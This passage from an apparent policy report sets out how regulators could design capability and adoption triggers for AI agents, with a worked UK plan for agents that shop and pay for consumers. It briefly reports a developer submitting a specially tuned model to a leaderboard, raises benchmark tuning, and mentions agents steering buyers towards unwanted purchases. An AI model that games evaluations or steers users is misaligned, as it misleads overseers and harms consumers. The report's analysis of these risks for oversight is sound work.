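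Test results still need some interpretation. Sarma and colleagues point out that the danger of a new capability depends on whether it changes the balance between attackers and defenders. A model that finds software flaws quickly is less worrying if defenders get it first and can install the fixes in time.

Consumer, privacy and market harms need triggers based on adoption. In the ICO's "just good enough to be everywhere" scenario, agents are widespread but stay weak, so a capability trigger would never fire. To monitor market power, the regulator could track the share of agent activity that runs on one company's models.

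Some damage depends on both what agents can do and how widely they are used. Agents can start a bank run only if they can move deposits without approval and enough customers have given them permission. The share of a bank's deposits that agents could move without asking anyone can cover both conditions in one indicator. Where no such indicator exists, the regulator has to combine two, and it matters a great deal whether the trigger requires both to reach their thresholds or only one.

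Suppose each indicator fires in 80% of cases where action is needed and in 10% of cases where it isn't, and that their errors are independent:

| Rule | Fires when action is needed | Fires when it isn't |
|---|---|---|
| One indicator alone | 80% | 10% |
| Both must cross their thresholds | 64% | 1% |
| Either may cross its threshold | 96% | 19% |

California uses "and" for its heavier duties, which spares small companies but misses some dangerous models. The EU uses something closer to "or", since a model can qualify through its computing power or a decision by the Commission. For irreversible harm, "or" is usually the better choice, as long as the first response imposes little burden. Real indicators often share a data source and are wrong at the same time, so adding a second one will usually help less than it does in the table.

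### Automatic triggers and review triggers

An automatic trigger brings a response into force when an indicator crosses its threshold, while a review trigger only requires someone to look at the evidence and decide what to do.

Sarma and colleagues warn against treating indicators as "trip wires" for automatic responses. They argue that thresholds are hard to specify in advance, that people dispute their importance when a model reaches them, and that the right response depends on circumstances nobody can fully anticipate. They also point out that no single milestone has led to a dramatic change in policy, even though AI has passed professional exams, outgrown tests that researchers expected to last for years, and spread very quickly among consumers.

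The first three points are strong, and the disputes over ChatGPT and GPT-5.3-Codex support them. The argument from experience is weaker because governments had generally not promised to act when a model passed an exam. This history shows only that milestones rarely lead to action by themselves.

Sarma and colleagues want explicit triggers for reassessment. They say officials should revise plans that assume slow progress if, for example, AI can complete software projects lasting several weeks on its own, or if it substantially automates more than half of AI research. But officials can fail to hold a review, or hold one and change nothing. The EU has been reviewing its computing threshold since at least 2025. Xavier prefers "if-then" controls that take effect automatically, such as tighter access, independent review or suspension, together with a general review every three or six months. He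 acknowledges that he hasn't tested this framework.

Whether to act immediately or wait for a review depends largely on the cost of a false alarm. Suppose that action is needed 60% of the time when an indicator crosses its threshold. Suppose also that a review takes six months and always reaches the right answer, and that each month of delay costs the public £1 million if action was needed. Waiting for the review then costs £3.6 million on average.

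Suppose an automatic duty to report incidents would cost firms £2 million if it turned out to be unnecessary, or £0.8 million on average. The regulator should then impose it at once. But if an unnecessary ban would cost £20 million, or £8 million on average, the regulator should hold the review before imposing one. This example assumes that the review always ends in the right decision, which makes it look better than it is. If half of a regulator's reviews end without any decision, the case for automatic responses becomes much stronger.

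A regulator can combine automatic triggers with officials' discretion by setting a default response. Once a trigger was met, the response would take effect after 60 days unless a named decision-maker published reasons for stopping it. Officials could still stop the response, but they could no longer easily avoid a decision by delaying it.

### Gaming, obsolete metrics and political override

Once a threshold has consequences, companies have a reason to stay just below it. A developer could stop training at nine-tenths of the limit, or a platform could count the users of each feature separately. PPC Land's *ChatGPT faces EU risk rules after declaring 159.1 million users* (2026) notes that OpenAI's figure of 159.1 million users covers only people who use ChatGPT's search feature, and that the Commission relies on figures companies declare themselves.

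Companies can influence test results too. Sarma and colleagues describe how Meta submitted a specially tuned version of its Llama 4 Maverick model to a public leaderboard that differed substantially from the version it released. A regulator should therefore buy or download the agent as an ordinary customer would, and test that copy. A power like the Commission's to designate a model below the threshold also helps, because a company then gains less by stopping just short of it.

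An indicator can become useless even if nobody cheats. MMLU is a set of exam questions from 57 subjects on which human experts score around 90%. GPT-3 scored about 43% in 2020, so a trigger at 90% would have seemed suitably demanding. GPT-4 reached 86.4% in 2023, and many later models scored in the high 80s, where a difference of a few points was no longer a good guide to which model was better. Models could have improved enormously at other things for a long time without reaching the trigger. The EU's computing threshold has the opposite problem, since it now covers more and more models that are no longer exceptional.

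American air-quality rules show how a regulator can replace an indicator. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) first measured all airborne particles, because early concern was about visible black smoke. Studies later linked the worst health effects to smaller particles, so the agency narrowed its standard to those under 10 micrometres across, then added limits for those under 2.5. Regulators reviewing a trigger should likewise check whether the indicator is still the right one, as well as whether the threshold is right.

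Politicians can override even a well-designed trigger, and in a democracy they should be able to. To keep overrides visible, a law could require ministers to publish their reasons and make each override expire after, say, six months unless they renew it.

It also helps if the body that takes the measurements is separate from the one that decides how to respond. In 1974 the cargo doors on some DC-10 aircraft failed in flight, and critics said that the manufacturer, the aviation regulator and the White House had all resisted the accident investigators' recommendations. The next year Congress made the investigators, the National Transportation Safety Board, independent of the transport department. The board has since made more than 10,000 recommendations across all forms of transport, and authorities have carried out over 80% of them. For agents, the AI Security Institute could run the tests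 and publish the results, so that ministers couldn't easily hide a bad one, although they could still ignore it. The FCA or the CMA could then decide on the response.

### Responses to prepare beforehand

A trigger is useful only if its response is ready. The easiest response to prepare is a reporting duty, because a regulator can write the form, define an incident and choose who receives the reports in advance. The regulator should also give people other ways to report incidents. The AI Office has launched one tool for complaints from the public and another for whistleblowers, according to 1848's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026), which makes it harder for a company to conceal an incident. From the first day, the regulator also needs the power to punish companies that fail to report. The AI Office lacked this power when OpenAI failed to report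 its May incident.

In supervised live testing, a company offers a product to a limited number of real customers while the regulator watches. The FCA already runs a scheme of this kind for AI. A trigger could require any agent with a new power, such as taking out loans, to start in such a scheme. The regulator would have to decide beforehand how many customers may take part, who compensates them for mistakes and what result would end the trial. It would also need enough staff to prevent a queue, which would in effect ban the agents waiting in it.

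A regulator can usually revise a statutory code, which explains how to comply with a law, faster than Parliament can pass an Act, but consultation still takes months. The regulator could therefore consult now on two versions of a chapter of the code, one for agents that ask before acting and one for agents that don't, and bring the second into force when the trigger is met.

Standby powers, which Parliament grants in advance and the regulator may use only under conditions set in law, are stronger. They save the most time, since passing a law is often the slowest step, but they are the easiest to misuse. The American export controls on Fable 5 relied on a broad existing power without a published test. A law granting a standby power over agents should specify the indicator that triggers it, the products it covers and the longest time it can last.

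A rule can include a date for its own review or expiry. A review clause requires someone to reconsider the rule, while an expiry clause ends it unless someone renews it. Britain's Coronavirus Act had both. Most of its temporary powers expired after two years, and MPs voted every six months on whether to keep them.

Expiry protects well against false alarms, so it suits expensive restrictions such as a ban on agents making payments. It is riskier for basic protections, because a useful refund rule could lapse when Parliament is busy. Companies may also wait out a temporary rule instead of redesigning their products. For rules that most people will want to keep, a review clause is usually enough, provided somebody carries out the review.

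### How rarely regulators plan to revise their rules

In *Planned adaptation in risk regulation*, McCray, Oye and Petersen (2010) looked for American programmes that had committed to reconsidering their rules and had arranged to gather new evidence for doing so, a combination they called planned adaptation. From a legal survey and conversations with lawyers and officials, they collected 32 initiatives that people had reported as reviews of existing rules, most of them in health, safety and the environment.

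Only five of the 32 initiatives qualified. More than half failed an earlier test, because McCray and colleagues couldn't confirm that the initiative had happened or because it had changed nothing substantial. Six of these were promises to review an agency's rules every two, three or five years, and they couldn't confirm that any had been kept. Other agencies changed rules without gathering new evidence, or gathered it but left their rules as they were. For example, the road safety agency published a series of studies on the effects of its past rules, but its staff knew of no case where anyone had used them to adjust a rule.

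Presidents Carter, Reagan, George H. W. Bush and Clinton all ordered agencies to review their existing rules, with less success than one might expect. Only Bush's 1992 initiative, which gave agencies 90 days, left a public record of what they did, and one of his advisers later found it difficult to identify specific changes that resulted.

The five that qualified covered air pollution, aviation safety, medicines, and nutrition standards for people and for animals. Air pollution is the most developed. Congress required the EPA to review its standards for six pollutants every five years, starting in 1980, and later paid for a ten-year research programme on particles to inform the reviews. The agency often missed the deadline, and it began several reviews only after opponents sued. But it completed reviews for all six pollutants, tightening some standards and relaxing others. Because the law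 set a deadline, outsiders could enforce it, which they couldn't have done if Congress had only asked the agency to keep its standards up to date.

The share of American rules that include plans for their own revision is probably much lower than the five in 32 that McCray and colleagues found, because they searched informally and started with initiatives that already had a reputation for reviewing rules. Their survey is also old and covers only one country. Interest in planned revision has at least spread. In 2016 the International Risk Governance Council held a conference on using it for self-driving cars, synthetic biology and precision medicine, which it summarised in *Planning Adaptive Risk Regulation* (2018).

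Regulators have understandable reasons to avoid planned revision. Officials told McCray and colleagues that they barely had the resources to write new rules, let alone reopen old ones. A regulator that changes its mind may look weak, and companies may resist spending money to comply with a rule that might soon disappear. McCray and colleagues suspect that many firms would prefer a poor rule to a changing one. In the cases they found, the pressure to adapt generally came from outside the agency, often from Congress. Parliament should therefore probably write the review dates for agents into law instead of leaving them to the ICO or the FCA.

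The reviews also need money. Scientists once updated the American nutrition standards about every five years. After the programme lost its core funding in 1995, they could update them only when enough sponsors agreed to pay for each review. Five years between reviews would be far too long for AI agents, even with reliable funding. A yearly review seems more realistic, with a budget that covers the tests and surveys it depends on.

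## A worked plan for agents that buy and pay for consumers

Suppose one UK regulator oversees agents that shop and pay for consumers, though in practice the CMA and the FCA would share the job. In December 2026, it has to decide which rules to start writing, which to hold back, and what would change those decisions.

### Shopping agents in late 2026

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Wallet on 13 November 2026. It lets the company's personal agents, called dots, pay with American Express, Mastercard and Visa cards. Pogorelec (2026), in *ChatGPT Wallet lets agents pay without seeing your card number*, explains that the user checks the items, total and card, then approves the purchase with a face scan, fingerprint or similar method. The card network issues a substitute card number, so the agent and the shop never see the real one.

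For now, only adults in the US who subscribe to ChatGPT Pro can use the wallet. But OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026) reports that 1.2 billion people use ChatGPT each week, so a wider release could change the market quickly. Users may also soon stop approving each purchase. Steele's *OpenAI rolls out ChatGPT Wallet to let Dots AI agents make purchases* (2026) reports that OpenAI expects them to delegate more over time.

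Amazon blocks other companies' agents, and retailers disagree about how much to let agents do, as PYMNTS's *AI Agents Knock. Retailers Decide How Wide to Open the Door* (2026) reports. Shops that welcome agents may still reject them by accident because their fraud filters treat automated buyers as suspicious. OpenAI has asked shops to recognise agents by a digital signature on their requests, which would also make agents' visits easier to count.

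Nobody has settled who pays when an agent buys the wrong thing. PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (2026) describes a discussion of the problem at a US banking conference. A bank may see what an agent spent but not what the customer authorised, and the grounds for disputing a payment differ between credit and debit cards. An enforcement lawyer from New York argued that the AI provider should bear the loss when its software exceeds its instructions. That seems fair, since the customer can't inspect or repair the agent, but it only works if somebody has a record of the instructions. ChatGPT Wallet creates one each time a user approves a purchase, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Launches ChatGPT Wallet With Amex, Mastercard and Visa* (2026).

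A group of global banks is also worried that shopping agents could outpace consumer protections and expose card details, Revell (2026) reports in *Banks warn AI shopping agents could increase risk of scams*. Banks aren't neutral, though, because they may lose business if technology companies take over payments.

### Step 1: place the present on the grid

Many people already ask AI what to buy. PYMNTS estimates that 48% of online shoppers do (*48% of Online Shoppers Now Use AI Before Buying*), and Visa's chief product officer puts the figure at 72% of US consumers (Forestell 2026, *Your AI Just Bought You a Couch. Are You Okay with That?*).

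Far fewer consumers want AI to pay for them than to help them shop. Visa found that 56% would let an agent search and compare products, but fewer than 40% would give it their saved payment details. In Visa research reported by The Paypers, 60% would not let an agent spend anything without prior approval. Forrester's *Consumers Aren’t Ready To Delegate Payments To AI Agents* found that three-quarters of adults surveyed in the US, UK and Canada were uncomfortable with agents paying on their own, even within limits the adults had set. *Consumers want AI to help them shop* (Sandle, 2026) reports similar reluctance in Europe.

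People don't always do what they say in surveys, and demand for these products has been erratic. Meta's Muse app topped Apple's App Store ranking ten days after its launch, according to PYMNTS's *Meta’s Muse Tops ChatGPT as AI Agents Head for Checkout* (2026). OpenAI's earlier Instant Checkout did less well. OpenAI launched it in autumn 2025 and soon changed course, according to Inquisitr's *ChatGPT Wallet lets AI agents shop and pay for Pro users* (2026).

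Merchants in the UK and US say that agents are involved in 3% of transactions, according to Home of Direct Commerce's *New research on agentic commerce finds gap between consumer and merchant expectations*. "Involved" could mean that an agent found the product and a person paid for it, so the share that agents pay for is probably lower.

Capability is harder to judge. People scored 92% on GAIA, a test of general AI assistants, when GPT-4 with plugins scored 15%. By March 2026 the best agents scored in the mid-to-high 80s, although DRCF warns that developers may have tuned them to the test. In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on tasks from the work of Epoch AI, a research group, and none met Epoch AI's standard for an employee. Neither test measures how often an agent buys the wrong thing.

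The regulator can therefore be fairly sure that adoption is low, but it can't be sure whether capability is low or high. It might roughly estimate a 95% chance of low adoption and a 60% chance of high capability. If the two are independent, there is a 57% chance that the present resembles the ICO's "agents in waiting" scenario and a 38% chance that it resembles "scarce, simple agents".

No official survey appears to count UK households that let agents pay, so the rest of the plan depends on assumptions:

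| Assumption | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Lead time for a new rule | 18 months | Invented |
| Doubling time for the length of tasks agents can do | 3.6 months, or 7 if progress is slower | Chosen to be near METR's measured rates |
| Task length at which shops must prove their identity to agents | 160 hours | Invented |
| Households where an agent paid for something in the past month | 2% | Invented |
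| Doubling time for the odds that a household uses one | 6 months | Invented |
| Household share at which spending limits must be in force | 20% | Invented |

### Step 2: work back from the lead time

Criminals can use agents too. An agent that could complete projects lasting 160 hours, about a month of full-time work for a skilled person, might be able to build and run a convincing fake shop, with its own reviews and customer service. The regulator wants genuine shops to have a way of proving their identity before that happens. It can calculate when to start work on the rule:

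starting level = level at which the rule must be in force ÷ 2^(lead time ÷ doubling time)

If task length doubles every 3.6 months, it grows 32-fold in 18 months, so the regulator would have to start when agents could do 5-hour tasks. If it doubles every seven months, it grows about sixfold in that time, and the regulator could wait until agents could do tasks of about 27 hours.

METR's central estimate had already reached 12 hours in February 2026. From there, agents would reach 160 hours around March 2027 at the faster rate and around April 2028 at the slower one. A rule that the regulator starts writing now would take effect in June 2028, about 15 months late at the faster rate and about two months late at the slower one. Setting a trigger for this rule would therefore be pointless. The regulator should start writing it immediately and ask payment companies to check new shops more carefully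 in the meantime.

These dates are rough because the doubling time may not stay constant, given the uneven difficulty that Nguyen and Fithian found. A criminal would also need to get past a model's safeguards. But METR's software tasks are a better guide to how well an agent can build a fake shop than to how well it can buy shoes.

### Step 3: do the same for adoption

Adoption often follows an S-shaped curve, growing slowly at first, then fast, then slowly again. A simple way to model this is to keep doubling the odds, which are the share of households that use agents divided by the share that don't. The share itself can't keep doubling, because it would soon exceed 100%.

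At 2%, the odds are 2 to 98, or about 0.02. At 20%, they are 20 to 80, or 0.25, which is 12.25 times higher. That takes about 3.6 doublings, or 22 months if the odds double every six months:

| Months from now | 0 | 6 | 12 | 18 | 24 | 30 | 36 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of households | 2% | 4% | 8% | 14% | 25% | 40% | 57% |

To have spending limits in force when the share reaches 20%, the regulator has to start work 18 months earlier, when the share is about 3%. On these assumptions, that is less than four months from now.

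The curve assumes that every household will eventually use an agent to pay. If only 40% ever do, growth slows sooner, and uptake takes about 25 months to rise from 2% to 20%. The surveys make such a ceiling plausible, but the regulator shouldn't count on the extra time, since people may change their minds once their friends use agents without trouble.

### Step 4: allow for error

The regulator could act when its central estimate reaches a threshold, or when the upper end of the estimate's 95% range does. The second option is more cautious but causes more false alarms.

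Suppose it measures capability 100 times. In 50 cases the true value is twice the threshold, so it should act, and in the other 50 the true value is half the threshold. The typical error (one standard deviation) is a factor of two either way, about the same uncertainty as in METR's February estimate. Apart from the comparison with METR's estimate, these numbers are invented.

| Trigger | Missed alarms out of 50 | False alarms out of 50 |
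|---|---|---|
| Central estimate reaches the threshold | 8 | 8 |
| Upper end of the range reaches the threshold | 0 | 42 |

The cautious trigger avoids eight missed alarms but causes 34 extra false ones. It is worth using if a missed alarm does more than about four times as much harm as a false one. But if the regulator ought to act in only ten of the 100 cases, a missed alarm has to do about 39 times as much harm. The cautious trigger therefore suits responses that impose little burden, such as reporting duties, and the central estimate suits more burdensome ones.

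In METR's revised figures, the upper end of the range passed five hours with GPT-5 in August 2025, and the central estimate passed it with Claude Opus 4.5 that November. Going by the upper end, which is more cautious, would therefore have gained about three months.

The choice matters less for adoption. If 3% of a random sample of 5,000 households let agents pay, the 95% range is only about 2.5% to 3.5%. A trigger based on the upper end would fire about six weeks before one based on the central estimate. But the range doesn't account for people who misunderstand the question, or who don't know that their shopping app used an agent.

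### Step 5: set three levels of response

The regulator now has enough to write its triggers. Every threshold, deadline and period in this table is invented:

| | Level 1: report | Level 2: limit | Level 3: stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indicator | Households where an agent paid in the past month | The same | Test purchases in which an agent pays a fraudster or exceeds its budget |
| Threshold | Upper end of the estimate reaches 2% | Central estimate reaches 3% | 2% in two monthly tests in a row |
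| Response | Providers label payments, keep records of what users authorised and report incidents | Spending limits by default, and refunds from the provider when an agent exceeds its instructions | The agent must get approval for every purchase |
| Owner | Head of data | Head of consumer policy | Chief executive |
| Deadline | In force within 3 months | Consultation within 30 days, in force within 18 months | Order within 7 days, which expires after 90 days unless renewed |
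| Standing down | Below 1% for a year | Below 2% for a year | Below 0.5% in two monthly tests in a row |

Level 1 would be triggered as soon as the first survey confirmed the assumed 2%. It comes first partly because Level 2 depends on it. Without a record of what the customer authorised, the provider and the customer could argue indefinitely about whether the agent had exceeded its instructions.

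The spending limit in Level 2 is only a default, so a user who trusts an agent could raise it. A false alarm would therefore do fairly little harm. The default also fits the surveys, in which most people say they want more control than a fully independent agent would give them.

Level 3 applies to one agent at a time. With 1,000 test purchases a month, an agent whose true failure rate was 1% would almost never fail 2% of them two months in a row by chance. The CMA already uses AI agents to look for drip pricing, in which shops add fees during checkout. DRCF says the CMA does this at scale, so a regulator could probably adapt similar tools to make the test purchases.

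Until Level 2 takes effect, the regulator has to rely on existing law. For banks' own agents, that includes the senior managers regime, under which the FCA can hold bosses responsible for wrongdoing, as Reuters reported. The regime may not cover an agent from a technology company.

### Running the plan through four futures

The regulator then tries the three levels in each of the ICO's futures. The growth rates are invented:

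| Future | Assumed adoption | What happens | Main problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scarce, simple agents | Falls to 1% | Level 3 restricts the worst agents | Few incident reports, because Level 1 never fires |
| Just good enough to be everywhere | Odds double every 6 months | All three levels fire, and spending limits arrive at about 20% | Too few staff to test and restrict so many weak agents |
| Agents in waiting | Falls to 1% | No level fires | A few users may let agents move large sums unseen |
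| Ubiquitous agents | Odds double every 3 months | Levels 1 and 2 fire, but spending limits arrive at about 66% | The rule comes too late |

In the "agents in waiting" scenario, an agent could lose a wealthy customer £50,000 while household use stayed at 1%, and under the plan no provider would have to report it. The regulator should therefore also apply Level 1 to any provider that lets its agents pay without approval, however few customers it has. This change would also help in the "scarce, simple agents" scenario.

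In "just good enough to be everywhere", the regulator could test the most popular agents every month and the rest every quarter. It would catch some bad agents later, but most customers would be using an agent it had tested recently.

The plan fails more seriously in the "Ubiquitous agents" scenario. By the time the limits took effect, two-thirds of households would be using agents to pay, and unlimited spending would already be entrenched. Lowering the thresholds would help a little, but the main problem is the 18-month delay.

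### What a shorter lead time buys

Suppose the regulator drafted the spending limits now, consulted on them before any trigger fired, and obtained the necessary powers in advance. If this cut the time from trigger to rule to six months, far fewer households would be using agents when the limits arrived:

| Odds of use double every | Share when limits take effect, 18-month lead time | Share with a 6-month lead time |
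|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 66% | 11% |
| 6 months | 20% | 6% |
| 9 months | 11% | 5% |

A better forecast would be much less useful than a shorter lead time. Even if the regulator knew that the odds would double every three months, it would still need to start an 18-month process when only 0.4% of households used agents to pay. A survey of 5,000 households would include about 20 of them, too few to persuade ministers. With a six-month lead time, the regulator could wait until about 6% of households used agents to pay, when the same survey would include around 300.

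The same is true of capability. These are the task lengths at which the regulator would have to start work on the shop-identity rule:

| Lead time | Task length doubles every 3.6 months | Task length doubles every 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| 18 months | 5 hours | 27 hours |
| 12 months | 16 hours | 49 hours |
| 6 months | 50 hours | 88 hours |
| 3 months | 90 hours | 119 hours |

With 18 months' lead time, the two forecasts give starting points that differ more than fivefold, so choosing the wrong one is a serious mistake. With six months, they differ less than twofold.

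Better measurement also gains less time than faster rule-making. At the faster doubling rate, correcting an error as large as the factor of 2.3 that ErnestScribbler calculated would change the starting date by about four months. Cutting the lead time from 18 months to six gains a year.

Preparing rules early has drawbacks. Officials may spend months on a rule they never use, and a draft from 2026 could fit the agents of 2028 badly. A regulator that rushes the final consultation will also make more mistakes. Forecasts are probably more useful for deciding which drafts are worth preparing than for predicting the exact month when a threshold will be reached.

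### Step 6: watch for failure and set review dates

The plan could go wrong even if everyone followed it. The regulator should look out for the following signs (the numbers are again invented):

- Complaints about agents rise for two quarters while labelled payments stay flat. Some agents are probably paying without labels.
- Most users approve purchases in under two seconds. They have probably stopped reading what they approve.
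- Agents pass the monthly tests, but their customers claim more refunds. The test shops no longer resemble real ones.
- The odds of use double in less than four months, twice in a row. The lead time for Level 2 is too long.
- A deadline slips. If the spending limits arrive three months late, about 26% of households will be using agents to pay, instead of 20%.
- Returns and cancellations rise although agents stay within their budgets. The agents may be steering people towards things they don't want.

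Steering needs particular attention because none of the three levels measures it. In the research reported by The Paypers, nearly 40% of Americans had bought something they wouldn't otherwise have considered after using an AI agent or tool. Some were no doubt pleased, but a customer can approve a purchase after being misled, and the approval record wouldn't show that.

The review timetable assigns each check to someone:

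| When | What the regulator does | Who |
|---|---|---|
| Every month | Tests agents and compares labelled payments with complaints | Head of data |
| Every quarter | Surveys households and recalculates the doubling times and starting points | Chief economist |
| Every six months | Rehearses a Level 3 order with a provider | Chief executive's office |
| Every December, from 2027 | Publishes its false and missed alarms, and revises the thresholds and the grid | The board |
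| Within two weeks of a major launch | Checks whether the new product changes any assumption | Head of consumer policy |

Major launches would include a UK release of ChatGPT Wallet and a decision by any large provider to stop asking for approval before each purchase.

### A checklist for judging a plan

Someone who has to judge a plan like this one, including an official who wrote it, could ask:

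1. Which harm does each rule prevent, and would the chosen indicator rise before that harm became common?
2. Does the lead time match how long the regulator's last few rules took?
3. Has the regulator worked back from the lead time to a starting level, and have agents already passed it?
4. Does the data exist today, and can the regulator get it without relying on the company it is about to restrict?
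5. Who has to act, by what date, and could an outsider tell if they were late?
6. How many false and missed alarms does the regulator expect, and does each response cost little enough to justify them?
7. In which future does the plan fail?
8. Could the regulator use each response tomorrow, with the powers, staff and draft text it has now?
9. What would end each response?

The example plan isn't ready by this standard. The regulator would first have to commission the household survey, and it would probably need a new Act of Parliament before it could restrict an agent within seven days.
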